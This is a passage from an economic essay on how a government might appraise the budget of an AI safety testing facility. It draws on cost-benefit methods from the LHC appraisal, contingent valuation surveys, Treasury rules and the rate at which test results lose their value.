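An analyst who stops at €1 trillion gets an expected loss of €7 billion a year, and one who continues to €100 trillion gets €31 billion. More than half of the larger figure comes from the last row, which is the least understood. The illustrative facility would have to cut the expected loss by about 0.9% in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The second condition is hard to believe, since people accept small risks of death every day to save time or money. Robert Pindyck added that if the harm has a limit, a distribution without a fat tail can justify as much spending as one with a fat tail, so the shape of the tail does not by itself determine how much to spend.

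Weitzman had accepted that some limit was needed, and suggested something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, but the answer then depended heavily on the limit. Jones's model has a limit of this kind, because the most each person can lose from extinction is the value of the rest of their life. At €10 million each, a country of 50 million people can lose at most €500 trillion. That is so large that a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction can justify almost any research budget.

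Ian Martin and Pindyck pointed out a further problem with judging one catastrophe at a time. A country may face dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and several other sources, and a programme against each might look worthwhile by itself. But the programmes all draw on the same income, so each one the country pays for leaves people with less to spend on the next. The best choice may therefore be to leave some of the dangers unaddressed.

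The more practical difficulty in setting a facility's budget is that even a centre that never found anything useful could claim to lower the risk of death by 1 in 8 million, and no statistics would contradict it. A government should therefore ask for evidence of the steps between the facility's work and the lower risk, such as flaws that the testers found and developers then repaired. This brings back some of the guesses about people's decisions that the method had seemed to avoid, but without them the government cannot tell a good facility from a bad one.

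### Cheaper ways to save lives

Even if the facility prevents six deaths a year, a health minister could object that €64 million would prevent many more elsewhere. If a screening programme prevented one death for every €1 million spent, for example, the same money would prevent 64 deaths. The value of a statistical life is the most that a government should pay, on average, to prevent a death, but paying that much is not necessarily a good use of a limited budget.

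To match the screening programme, the facility would have to lower each person's risk of death by about 1 in 780,000 instead of 1 in 8 million. Someone who believes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone might still find this easy to believe, since it is only 1/7,800 of that risk. But if the risk is one in a million, the reduction is impossible, because it is larger than the risk itself.

The competing programme might also prevent harm from AI itself. Jackson draws on Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex technologies and argued that some failures are inevitable in tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are. If so, spending on limiting damage and recovering quickly may achieve more than more testing, especially against frequent, smaller incidents. A power company that can run its grid by hand is protected against attacks that no tester predicted. But recovery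 is impossible after extinction, so the comparison depends on which harms a government has in mind.

Once everyone who benefits from a cheap programme such as screening has received it, preventing the next death costs more. A rich country may already have funded most of its cheap programmes at home, but many opportunities remain abroad. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell have estimated that malaria prevention in poor countries saves a life for roughly $5,000, so €64 million could save more than 10,000 people. If a government answers that its duty is to its own residents, it must also leave foreigners out of the benefits of AI safety, which for a country of 50 million takes the return in Jones's model back down to about 6 cents per euro.

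## The case against relying on a net present value

The collider method, the value of information and the price of a small risk of death all put a monetary value on a safety facility's work. Many research policy specialists doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They also worry that officials who have a figure will favour whatever it includes.

### Why the benefits are hard to add up

*The benefits from publicly funded research* (Martin and Tang, 2007) identifies seven ways research benefits society: new knowledge, trained people, instruments and methods, networks of experts, problem-solving ability, new firms, and knowledge about society, such as why the public rejects a technology.

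They argue against a "linear model" in which research leads to a technology, the technology to an innovation, and the innovation to a benefit. Influence also runs backwards, since industry builds instruments that improve research. Benefits cross borders and may take decades to arrive. Each step also has other causes, because a successful product depends as much on marketing and customer feedback as on new technology. An analyst therefore can't simply trace spending through to its benefits.

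Small uncertainties about each step from research to benefit compound into a large uncertainty about the whole chain. Suppose an analyst knows only that research deserves between 20% and 60% of the credit for a technology, and that the same range applies to the technology's share of the credit for an innovation and the innovation's share of the credit for a benefit (invented figures). The analyst can then conclude only that research deserves between 0.8% and 21.6% of the credit for the benefit.

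For example, in 1976 Comroe and Dripps examined the publications behind major advances in treating heart disease and concluded that 62% of the key articles reported basic research. According to Martin and Tang, Grant and colleagues re-examined that work in 2003 and judged its method unreliable. They instead traced five clinical advances backwards through citations and found that only 2% to 21% of the underlying research was basic.

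The seven routes also overlap. Problem-solving ability is one route, but it is also part of what new graduates bring to an employer, so an analyst who priced both would count some of it twice. Martin and Tang conclude that nobody can give "a simple, quantitative answer" to how the benefits of basic research compare with its cost. Florio and colleagues left out the word "simple" when they quoted this in the LHC appraisal, which makes the claim sound more absolute. The omission is only slightly unfair, because Martin and Tang write elsewhere that attempts to add up all the benefits are "doomed to failure".

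They still think the benefits are large enough to justify considerable public spending, and cite studies that put the rate of return on public research at 20% to 50%. This is not a contradiction, because a minister can't decide which laboratory to fund from evidence that research pays on average, just as the British average of £8 per pound could not determine AISI's budget.

Martin and Tang were writing about basic research, and their objections apply less well to safety testing. When American testers found a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI repaired it within one business day, so nobody had to trace the testers' influence through decades of other people's work. How much harm the repair prevented is still very uncertain. All of their objections apply to long-term research on how to make AI systems behave as intended.

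### Firms that pay without calculating

According to Martin and Tang, *Impacts of research universities on technological innovation in industry* (Feller, Ailes and Roessner, 2002) reported that firms investing in university research do not attempt a cost-benefit analysis because it would be too complex and costly. If profit-seeking firms invest in research without one, perhaps governments do not need one either.

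The firms were partners of the Engineering Research Centers, which the US National Science Foundation created at universities in 1985. Parker (1997), in *The Engineering Research Centers (ERC) Program*, reports that of 355 firms in the survey, nearly 90% saw some benefit and nearly a quarter had developed a new product or process. Most of them paid membership fees, but these averaged only about $21,000, and a careful appraisal could easily cost more than that. By contrast, an appraisal costing a few hundred thousand euros is a minor expense for a budget of €100 million. A disappointed firm can also leave, and about one in six said they would definitely not continue the following year.

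One of the researchers later tried to produce figures. In a pilot study, *The Economic Impact of Engineering Research Centers*, Roessner, Manrique and Park (2010) tested whether it was possible to estimate the centres' economic impact, including the savings to local firms that hired their graduates.

### Describing CERN without a total

The OECD's *Report on the Impacts of Large Research Infrastructures on Economic Innovation* (2014), a study of CERN, shows what a government gets if it does not calculate a total. CERN's leaders asked for the study because they wanted an outside view that would not look self-serving. It draws on documents and interviews with 47 people. The OECD decided against estimating the economic output from each unit of research spending because critics had faulted the methods of earlier attempts. It also rejected counts of doctorates and papers, since both rise with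 funding in any research system without serious flaws. The same objection could be made to counting trainees in the collider method.

The study explains well how benefits came about. For example, CERN helped develop cancer treatment with particle beams partly because its managers let experts contribute to projects outside the laboratory's main mission. The director of a safety facility could copy that. But a finance minister could not learn from the study whether CERN's budget should be a tenth larger. Martin and Tang also point out that case studies mostly follow successes and ignore failures.

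### Risk, uncertainty and simulation

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they don't. A casino faces risk because it knows how often a roulette wheel will stop on red. A government trying to predict whether next year's AI models will be able to run a cyberattack unaided faces uncertainty, because it has no long record of similar years from which to calculate a probability.

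A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one in the LHC appraisal, needs a probability for every value that an uncertain quantity might take. If nobody knows those probabilities, the analyst has to guess them, and the simulation uses the guesses exactly as it would use recorded frequencies. Running more draws reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct a badly chosen range. With 10,000 draws, the sampling error in an estimated 9% chance of a loss is already only about 0.3 percentage points. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their LHC forecast depends on the distributions they assumed.

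The earlier worked example, in which a test catches 80% of dangerous models, shows how much this can matter. Suppose three analysts simulate the test's value. They disagree only about the range for the chance that the model is dangerous, and each treats every value in the range as equally likely:

| Range for the chance that the model is dangerous | Simulated chance that the test is worth over €100 million |
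|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 17% |
| 1% to 3% | 67% |
| 2% to 3% | 100% |

None of the three ranges is unreasonable. An official who saw only the third analyst's report would think the case was certain.

Many economists reply that a probability can express how strongly someone believes something, so an analyst can always supply one. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means the 67% is one analyst's opinion, and the official should be told whose opinion it is.

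Florio and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out benefits without known probabilities, and the remaining benefits still covered the LHC's cost. A safety facility's main benefit has no known probability, so their method would leave it out.

### Expert review and scoring

The usual alternative in science is expert review, in which specialists rank the proposals. They can judge whether a planned test would work, which an economist usually can't. But if a panel ranks 40 projects, the government still has to decide how many to fund, and that depends on what else the money could buy. In AI safety, many of the best-qualified reviewers work for the companies whose models the facility would test, or may want grants from it.

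Governments can also score proposals on several criteria. Italy chooses priority research infrastructures using eight criteria, including scientific excellence, socio-economic impact, access policies, governance and financial sustainability (Florio, 2022). Officials can then weight each criterion and add up the scores.

The weights can decide the result. Suppose a testing centre scores 9 out of 10 for security and 4 for training, and a fellowship programme scores 5 and 9. The testing centre wins by 7.0 to 6.6 if security has 60% of the weight, but the fellowships win by 7.0 to 6.5 if the two criteria count equally. The first set of weights treats a point of security as worth one and a half points of training, so it sets a rate of exchange between them, much as prices would. And nobody can judge from a score of 7.0 whether the centre is worth €100 million.

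### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Instead of estimating how likely each future is, a government can look for a plan that would turn out tolerably well in all of them. Researchers at RAND developed a version of this approach called *robust decision making*, in which a computer tests each plan against a large number of possible futures and looks for the conditions in which it fails. A simple example needs only three futures. The figures are invented and show each plan's yearly net benefit in millions of euros:

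| Plan | AI proves mostly harmless | Some serious incidents | Severe danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facility | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €100 million a year | −60 | 150 | 900 |
| €300 million a year | −200 | 180 | 1,000 |

A plan's *regret* in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. One common rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. With no facility, the largest regret is €1,000 million, in the severe case. For the €300 million plan, it is €200 million, in the harmless case. The €100 million plan has the smallest, at €100 million, so it is the choice under this rule, which doesn't require any probabilities.

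The method still depends on the benefits in the table, which remain hard to estimate. If the largest facility's benefit in the severe case were €1,200 million instead of €1,000 million, the rule would select the €300 million plan. Someone also has to choose which futures to include, and an extreme one can dominate the result even though nobody has said how likely it is.

### Cost per research year

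A government that cannot price research might still compare how much research different programmes produce for the same money. In 2023, a group of models was used to make this comparison for programmes meant to bring people into AI safety. The unit was the *quality-adjusted research year*, a year of research weighted by who does it and what it is about.

For each participant, the models multiply the share of time spent on research by weights for the type of researcher, the person's ability and the relevance of the topic. They adjust for age and for the chance of leaving the field, and count each year's research as worth 20% less than the previous year's. They add this up over a career, subtract what the person would have produced without the programme, and divide the gain by the programme's cost.

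The weights are judgements. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a research scientist. Research on "trojans" (hidden behaviours planted in a model) counts ten times as much as research on making models resist hostile inputs. With these weights, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced an estimated 29,000 research years per million dollars, compared with 35 for paying a talented doctoral student for five years. The event's estimate is so high because it is based on the assumption that the event shifted the later research of many attendees very slightly, at a cost of about $15 each.

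Suppose the illustrative facility employs 200 full-time researchers who would otherwise do no safety research. If every weight is 1, it produces two research years for each €1 million of its budget. If the researchers are ten times as able as average and their topics ten times as relevant, it produces 200. The conference event looks far better in both cases, but a government could not replace a testing centre with such events.

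The measure counts research labour, so it leaves out most of the reasons for having a testing centre. A warning that stops a dangerous release counts only for the hours researchers spent on it, and the models give no weight to the work of politicians who act on it. A funder can use the models to help choose between two training schemes with similar aims, but a government can't use them to decide how many research years to buy, because a research year has no price.

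### What official rules ask for

British rules are close to the sceptics' position. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* is mandatory for departments planning significant spending. Officials must price benefits where they can, quantify those they can't price, and describe the rest. The Treasury considers effects on national security "generally unmonetisable", and its definition of national security includes cyber security and public safety.

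When the main benefits have no price, officials can use *cost-effectiveness analysis*, which compares the costs of different ways to reach the same objective. This is the usual method for defence, and officials could presumably use it for much of AISI's work. They can also use break-even analysis, but must then explain whether the benefits needed to cover the costs are likely.

The Treasury also forbids officials to reject a proposal just because its benefit-cost ratio is below some threshold. A proposal with a ratio below one can still be good value if its unpriced benefits are large enough, though it should face rigorous scrutiny. Officials may not use ratios to compare proposals with different objectives either. Under these rules, the illustrative facility's ratio of 0.36 would not rule it out, and the LHC's 1.2 would not count as evidence for funding a collider instead.

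For decisions that are hard to reverse, the Treasury suggests considering designs that leave room to change course later. But it warns that putting probabilities on possible futures can introduce "spurious accuracy".

Officials should normally compare the preferred plan with a cheaper version, a more ambitious version and carrying on as before. This partly answers whether AISI's extra £120 million should have been £12 million or £1.2 billion. However, the Treasury leaves the objectives to ministers, and a plan that misses them cannot count as value for money. If ministers decide that AISI must test every leading model before release, a £12 million plan may fail simply because it cannot meet that objective. Ministers have then judged how much testing is worth by setting the objective, without anyone having to put a figure on it.

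The European Commission has relaxed its rules too. Its guide for 2014 to 2020 was the first to cover research facilities, according to JASPERS, which advises on EU-funded projects. For 2021 to 2027, large projects funded from the EU's regional funds no longer need the Commission's approval, but EIPA, a training institute for European officials, notes that member states must still select the most cost-effective ones. The Commission's newer guidance, the *Economic Appraisal Vademecum*, supplements the old guide and is meant to simplify appraisal. These rules apply to regional funds, so they would not automatically cover an AI safety facility funded from another part of the EU budget.

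The White House budget office's Circular A-94 recommends cost-benefit analysis for US federal programmes. Its 1992 text allows cost-effectiveness analysis where pricing the benefits is unnecessary or impractical. The circular guides agencies but does not bind Congress, which could set a $10 million limit for the American testing center without any appraisal.

### Every budget implies a value

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that a funding decision implies a value even when nobody states one. A minister who funds the illustrative facility acts as if its other benefits are worth at least €64 million, the part of the cost not covered by the benefits from its trainees, software and readers, while refusing implies that the money would do more good elsewhere. Writing the figure down may expose an inconsistency, since a government might find that it had rejected a road barrier at €5 million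 per death avoided and then approved a safety facility at €20 million.

Sceptics can accept this and still object that such a value is only a limit, and that it is weak evidence of what the minister believed. The budget may have come from a compromise between departments or a wish to match another country. Calculating what a decision implies can help check it, but doesn't provide the missing evidence about what the facility will achieve.

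The two sides are closer than they first appear. Florio and colleagues did not want measurable benefits alone to decide funding, and they also list the scientific case and strategic and ethical issues as considerations. Martin and Tang use quantitative studies as evidence that research is worth funding. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether officials can be trusted with an incomplete figure.

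The Treasury's experience gives the sceptics some support. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios among the problems it set out to fix, although the Treasury says it does not simply rank projects with different objectives by their ratios. If an appraisal of a safety facility reported a ratio of 0.36, an official might well remember the ratio and forget that it left out the testing.

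## What people who never use the facility would pay

The collider method left the illustrative facility with a gap of €64 million a year, before counting existence value, the amount people would pay just for the knowledge. In a country with 50 million adults, that is €1.28 per adult a year. Most people would probably pay that much to have someone check AI systems for dangers. It is less certain that a survey could show this, or that the answer would belong in the total.

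### Asking people for a price

In a contingent valuation survey, an interviewer describes something the government could provide and asks whether the respondent would vote for it at a stated cost in extra tax. The price varies randomly between respondents, so the analyst can see how support falls as the price rises. Suppose 60% say yes at €5, 30% at €10 and 10% at €20. Then 10% of people would pay at least €20, another 20% at least €10, and another 30% at least €5, so the average is at least €5.50. The analyst multiplies the average by the population.

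The method became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans who minded the damage would never have visited that coast, so their loss was non-use value. Researchers working for the state of Alaska estimated that the typical household would pay about $31 to prevent another such spill, or $2.8 billion across the country. Exxon hired economists who disputed the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for damage claims, asked a panel led by economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow for advice.

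In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point, provided they followed strict rules. Interviewers should question a representative sample, preferably in person. They should ask for a yes or no to a stated price, because people make that kind of choice in shops and referendums but rarely have to name an amount. They should remind respondents that the money would no longer be available for other things, let them decline to answer, and ask for their reasons. Researchers should test whether people offer more for a larger good, and average over surveys from different dates, since people may be unusually alarmed soon after a disaster. When unsure about a design choice, they should pick the option that gives the lower figure.

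### A cup of coffee a year

The LHC's existence value of €3.2 billion comes from interviews with 1,027 students in Milan, Exeter, Paris and A Coruña in 2014 and 2015. Each student read a short summary of Wikipedia's article on the LHC and answered 28 questions, which took about 25 minutes. In one question, they chose how much they would pay each year for 30 years: nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2. About 73% chose a positive amount.

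According to *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016), Fabiola Gianotti, who later became head of CERN, said in 2008 that the laboratory cost taxpayers "a cup of coffee per year". The researchers centred the amounts students could choose from on that price. Forty-three percent of students picked the largest amount, €2. Some students might have paid more, so the limit may have made the result too low, but students could also infer from the choices what a reasonable answer would be.

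Florio and colleagues then assumed that 73% of graduates aged 18 to 74 in CERN's member states would pay, and that everyone without a degree would pay nothing. They added 21% for people in other countries, based on where CERN's visitors come from. They don't state the number of payers, but the yearly amount in their simulation averaged about €1.37, or €41 over 30 years, so €3.2 billion implies about 78 million payers out of 107 million graduates.

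Assuming that non-graduates would pay nothing is very cautious. Using students to represent graduates up to age 74 is less cautious, because Catalano and colleagues found that older students in the sample were less likely to offer to pay anything.

### €30 once or €2 a year

The interviewers also asked whether the students would pay €30 once. Only 14% said yes, while 49% said no and 37% didn't know. Yet 43% of the same students chose €2 a year, which adds up to €60 over 30 years and has a present value of about €39 at a 3% discount rate.

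Lack of cash may explain why some students preferred small payments, since 70% of the sample had no income of their own, but some of the answers are hard to explain this way. Before mentioning any price, the interviewers asked whether the students would contribute to the LHC's research at all, and 335 said no. Nearly half of them then chose a positive yearly amount, including 80 who chose €2. Students from richer families were more likely to accept the €30, as one would expect for a real purchase, but among students who offered a yearly amount, those from richer families were less likely to choose €2. Catalano and colleagues point out that anyone could afford such small sums. If so, the yearly answers may be better evidence of how many students approve of the LHC than of what it is worth to them.

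From the €30 question, Catalano and colleagues estimated an average one-off payment of €7.70 per person across 740 students. The average includes those who said no, so an analyst should apply it to every graduate, not only to the 73% who would pay something each year. It leaves out 282 students who answered "don't know" both to this question and to the earlier one about contributing at all. All the students faced the same price, so the researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate their answers at other prices. The result is still plausible, because if the 147 students who said yes would pay exactly €30 and the others nothing, the average would be about €6.

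Catalano and colleagues applied the one-off figure of €7.70 to all 481 million adults in the member states and got €3.7 billion, which they describe as in the same range as the appraisal's €3.2 billion. The totals are close mostly by luck, because the appraisal used the yearly question, which gives about €30 per graduate, nearly four times the one-off figure, but counted far fewer people. If it had used the one-off figure and still counted only graduates, existence value would have been about €0.8 billion.

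| How the analyst uses the students' answers | Existence value (€ billion) | LHC's net present value (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly amounts, graduates only, no discounting (as published) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Yearly amounts, graduates only, discounted at 3% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| €7.70 once, all adults in member states | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| €7.70 once, graduates only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| As above, with the 282 "don't knows" counted as zero | 0.6 | 0.3 |
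| No existence value | 0 | −0.3 |

The LHC's benefits exceed its costs if the students' answers are given any weight, but the surplus ranges from €0.3 billion to €3.4 billion. The published 9% chance of a loss reflects very little of that range, because the simulation varied only the yearly amount for existence value, between €0.10 and €2.

### Surveys of taxpayers

Later surveys questioned taxpayers instead of students. *A contingent valuation experiment about future particle accelerators at CERN* (Florio and Giffoni, 2020) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,005 French adults. Respondents chose between having new accelerators with higher taxes and having neither. Each answered yes or no to one of five starting prices, then to a higher price after a yes or a lower one after a no, and finally stated the most they would pay. The share who said yes to both prices was 38% when the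 starting price was €3 and 9% when it was €50.

In the sample, 48.5% would pay nothing, and the average depends on how the analyst treats them. A standard model, which assumes that people's values follow a bell curve, gave €3.97 a year. The curve extends below zero, so the model in effect gives negative values to people who may merely be indifferent, which lowers the average. A model that sets those people's values at exactly zero gave €16.93. The plain average of the largest amounts people said they would pay was €13.47. All three figures are higher than the €2.70 that adults in the member states paid for CERN in 2019, but the highest is more than four times the lowest. *Willingness-to-Pay for Science as a Public Good* (Florio and Giffoni, 2017), an earlier pilot study, valued the LHC's discoveries at €23 to €28 per person a year, more than ten times the most that the students could choose.

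What respondents learn during the survey matters too. Only 46% of the French sample had heard of CERN beforehand. Everyone then received a two-page description and a short film, which CERN staff had helped to prepare. The description mentioned medical uses of CERN's technology, and 77% of respondents agreed that its research helps to develop medical technology. Some of them were presumably offering money for better medicine, so their answers don't measure existence value alone. Florio and colleagues concede that the students' answers may also include some value for future uses.

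The largest of these surveys asked 10,448 people in nine countries about CERN's planned Future Circular Collider. *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* gives median answers in member states ranging from CHF 2 a year in France to CHF 20 in Switzerland. In non-member states, the median ranged from zero in Japan to CHF 24 in the United States. The report puts the total value to people in member states at 20 times the collider's cost and more than 11 times its benefits. For 380 million adults over 30 years, these ratios imply averages of about CHF 35 and CHF 23 per adult a year, both higher than the median in any member state surveyed. People who named large sums must therefore account for much of the total.

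Cost-benefit analysis uses average willingness to pay because it adds up what the good is worth to everyone, but the result of a referendum depends on the median voter. CERN costs the average resident of a member state about €2.50 a year, slightly more than the median French respondent was willing to pay. A majority in France might therefore vote against paying that much, even though the total value is far above the cost. CERN (2026) cites the surveys in its public case for the collider without mentioning this difference.

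About 34% of the people surveyed would pay nothing. EPJ's *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects* (2026) reports that some could not afford to pay, while others would rather spend the money elsewhere, such as on medical or climate research. The rest were "protest" respondents, who distrusted publicly funded programmes or international organisations, or thought that only those who benefit from CERN's research should pay for it. *Public Support and Ideological Resistance to Large-Scale Research Infrastructures* (2026), by Francesco Giffoni and colleagues, found that these opponents were often well educated, interested in science and richer than average, so explaining the science better would probably not win them over.

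Analysts often drop protest answers, which raises the average amount people say they would pay. In France this affected only 29 people, but it could matter much more for AI. Many people may refuse to pay for safety testing because they think AI companies should pay for it, and their refusal wouldn't show how much they value the testing.

### When the respondents are also at risk

Most people surveyed about the LHC had little personal stake in it. AI could harm almost anyone, so a resident who would pay €5 a year for a safety facility may want to protect themselves, protect other people, or satisfy their curiosity about what AI can do. Only curiosity corresponds to existence value in the LHC appraisal.

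Suppose 50 million adults would pay an average of €5 a year each, €4 for their own protection and €1 for the knowledge (invented figures). The survey total would be €250 million a year. If an analyst has already valued the protection at €200 million, based on the tests or the deaths they avoid, adding the survey total would count the protection twice and give €450 million instead of the correct €250 million.

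If people who never use the facility would each pay €1.28, that whole amount could be double counting. The break-even analysis required the facility to lower a person's risk of death by about 1 in 8 million, which is worth roughly €1.28 if a statistical life is worth €10 million. Someone who understood the facility's effect perfectly and cared only about their own safety would therefore offer €1.28 for a benefit the analysis had already counted. Jones's $100,000 value for avoiding a 1% risk of death is also a willingness to pay for protection, so an analyst should not add survey answers to it.

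An analyst could avoid double counting by using the survey to value the findings as a whole and dropping the separate estimates. But respondents would then have to judge how far a testing centre lowers risks that experts disagree about. Alternatively, the analyst could value protection separately and use the survey only for the rest. People may not know how to divide their answer between protection and knowledge, so researchers could instead tell a random half of the sample that another country's centre will run the same tests and pass on every warning. This half would get the protection anyway, so anything they still offered to pay would be for something else, such as knowledge or national pride.

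Some people would pay to make others safer, and whether to count that amount as a benefit depends on why they would pay it. Suppose a woman would pay €2 to make her neighbours safer. If she cares about their overall welfare, she should also mind the tax they will pay for the facility. Counting her concern for their safety but not for their tax overstates the benefit, so many economists would leave out both. If she cares only about their safety, whatever it costs them, the €2 should count.

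### Answers that ignore the size of the good

In a study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Defenders of contingent valuation reply that the questionnaire described all three numbers as small percentages of the bird population, so respondents had some reason to treat them alike. Many other surveys have found that people offer more for a larger good, though often not proportionally more.

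This problem could be worse for AI safety, because the good is a small change in a probability. Few people have any feeling for the difference between lowering everyone's risk by 1 in 8 million and lowering it by 1 in 800,000, although the second reduction is ten times as large. If people offer €10 for either, the survey has measured their approval of AI safety in general.

The French survey could not test whether people would offer less for a smaller collider, because its five versions differed only in their prices. Florio and Giffoni did find that people with more interest in science tended to offer more, as we would expect if the answers were meaningful. But those people might well have offered the same amount for a collider half the size.

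Surveys usually cover one cause at a time. To choose the prices in their French survey, Florio and Giffoni reviewed 65 studies of public goods, including environmental and cultural ones, and found an average willingness to pay of €23.53 per person a year. Someone who paid that average for 65 causes would spend about €1,530 a year. That is more than a tenth of the income of anyone earning less than €15,000, as 29% of the French sample did. Researchers who survey people about an AI safety facility should therefore remind them of other programmes that need money, such as pandemic laboratories and flood defences.

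Respondents also don't have to pay what they offer. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical and real payments across 28 studies and found that the hypothetical ones were typically about 1.35 times as large, and in some studies several times as large. To limit this, Florio and Giffoni had respondents promise in writing to answer honestly and told them that the results could influence decisions about CERN. They also made the hypothetical payment a tax, because people who promise a donation can later leave others to pay. This probably lowered the amounts offered, since some people dislike any new tax.

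If people said they would pay €5 a year, a 35% exaggeration would matter little for the illustrative facility. At €1.50, the corrected figure would be €1.11 and the gap would remain.

### Whose answers count

The LHC appraisal counted people outside CERN's member states, and leaving them out would lower its estimate of existence value by about €0.6 billion. The Future Circular Collider appraisal counted only adults in member states, although the median American offered to pay more than the median Swiss.

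CERN's member countries share its costs, so it makes sense to count what people in all those countries would pay. Only one country pays for a national AI safety facility, although people elsewhere benefit too. If 450 million adults abroad were also counted, an average willingness to pay of 13 cents across all 500 million would close the gap. But the government could not collect the foreigners' share, and its own taxpayers would still pay the whole €100 million.

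An analyst who counts foreigners' benefits must also count their losses. If a warning delays a model, customers abroad lose the use of it too, and they lose as much per person from a false alarm as customers at home do.

Counting only residents still gives foreigners some weight, because some residents would pay to protect people in other countries. Researchers could measure this by telling half the sample that the facility will share its warnings abroad and the other half that it will not. They would still have to decide whether to include this concern for others in the total. Surveys of adults count children, who have the most years to lose, only to the extent that their parents answer with them in mind.

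### Why opinion polls are no substitute

A brief search found no survey of what people would pay for AI safety, though one may exist. Opinion polls on AI are common. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

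An analyst can't convert the 86% into a monetary value, because someone who would pay €100 a year for an off switch and someone who would pay ten cents each count as one supporter. Respondents may also expect AI companies to pay. And a person can want strict rules for AI without seeing a need for a publicly funded testing centre.

The collider surveys show that general support for research can be much higher than willingness to pay for it. About 84% of the students in the LHC survey called funding research infrastructure important or fundamental, but only 14% would pay €30. In France, 68% thought CERN's research should intensify in the coming decades, but only about half would pay anything towards it.

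### A survey to test €1.28

Researchers could interview 3,000 adults who match the population in age, income, education and region. The interviewers would explain what the facility does, what it has found and missed, and what the government already spends on similar dangers. Both supporters and critics of the facility should check this explanation, because the facility's staff might make it too favourable. Each respondent would then vote for or against a yearly tax of €0.50, €1.28, €5, €15 or €50, chosen at random, for as long as the facility operates. With 600 people at each price, a 60% vote in favour would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

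To test whether answers depend on the facility's size, the survey would describe to half the sample a facility that runs four times as many tests and prevents four times as much harm. It would also tell some people in each half that warnings from abroad will protect the country anyway, which would help to separate what people would pay for protection from what they would pay for knowledge. Before the interviews, the researchers should publish how they will treat protest answers and "don't knows" and which statistical model they will use, because the choice of model alone changed the French average by a factor of four. They should repeat the survey a year later, in case a recent AI incident affected the first answers.

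The facility would probably pass. If the share of people who would pay nothing were the same as in France, the others would need to be willing to pay only about €2.50 a year on average. Even the lowest French average for a collider, €3.97, would come to €199 million a year from 50 million adults, three times the gap. But that average had a margin of error from €0.74 to €7.20, so a survey of similar size, analysed the same way, might not show whether the true figure was above €1.28.

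Many other worthy causes would also pass such a low threshold. People who would pay €4 a year for the AI safety facility might pay the same for a new telescope or a restored wetland. Comparing what people would pay for the two sizes of facility would be more useful for setting a budget. If they would pay €4 for the smaller one and €4.10 for one that does four times as much, their answers would support having a facility but give almost no reason to choose the larger one.

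## How long the facility's results stay useful

The LHC appraisal counted 33 years of costs, but some of the benefits it counted last much longer. Florio and colleagues assumed that a student who finished training at the LHC in 2025 would earn a higher salary until 2065, and they forecast papers citing the LHC's work until 2050. But they assumed that suppliers' extra sales would last only five years, and that someone outside physics who started using the free program ROOT would most likely use it for three to ten years. The salary gains arrive over so many years that discounting them at 3% roughly halves their total.

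Long spans suit physics because its measurements rarely go out of date. The Higgs boson, which theorists proposed in 1964, was still worth looking for in 2012, and its mass will be the same in 2065. But a finding that one AI model can get past one kind of network defence is useful mainly while people use that model and that defence. Five months after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's second upgrade. Findings about downloadable models stay useful longer, because copies remain in circulation after the developer has moved on.

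### What a result is worth if its value decays

Suppose a result is worth V euros a year at first, and this yearly value shrinks at a rate d. After t years it is worth V × e^(−dt) a year, and discounting at a rate r reduces that to V × e^(−(r + d)t). Adding this up over all future years gives a simple formula:

Present value = V / (r + d)

Decay and discounting have the same effect on the total, so the formula just adds the two rates. If the value halves every h years, d is 0.693/h. For a one-year half-life, d is 0.69 and not 0.5, because the value shrinks continuously throughout the year. The table gives the present value as a number of years of the initial benefit:

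| How long the result lasts | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| Ten-year half-life | 12.6 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Three-year half-life | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| One-year half-life | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.35 |

The choice of discount rate, which economists often dispute, matters for a collider because its results last. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% cuts the value of a lasting result by 80%, but cuts the value of a result with a one-year half-life by only 5%. Extending that half-life to two years nearly doubles the result's value. An analyst appraising an AI safety facility should therefore worry much less about the discount rate than about how fast the results age.

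### How fast tests age

Nobody seems to have directly measured how long a safety test stays useful, but there is good evidence of how fast the models change. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, double about every 3.6 months. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026.

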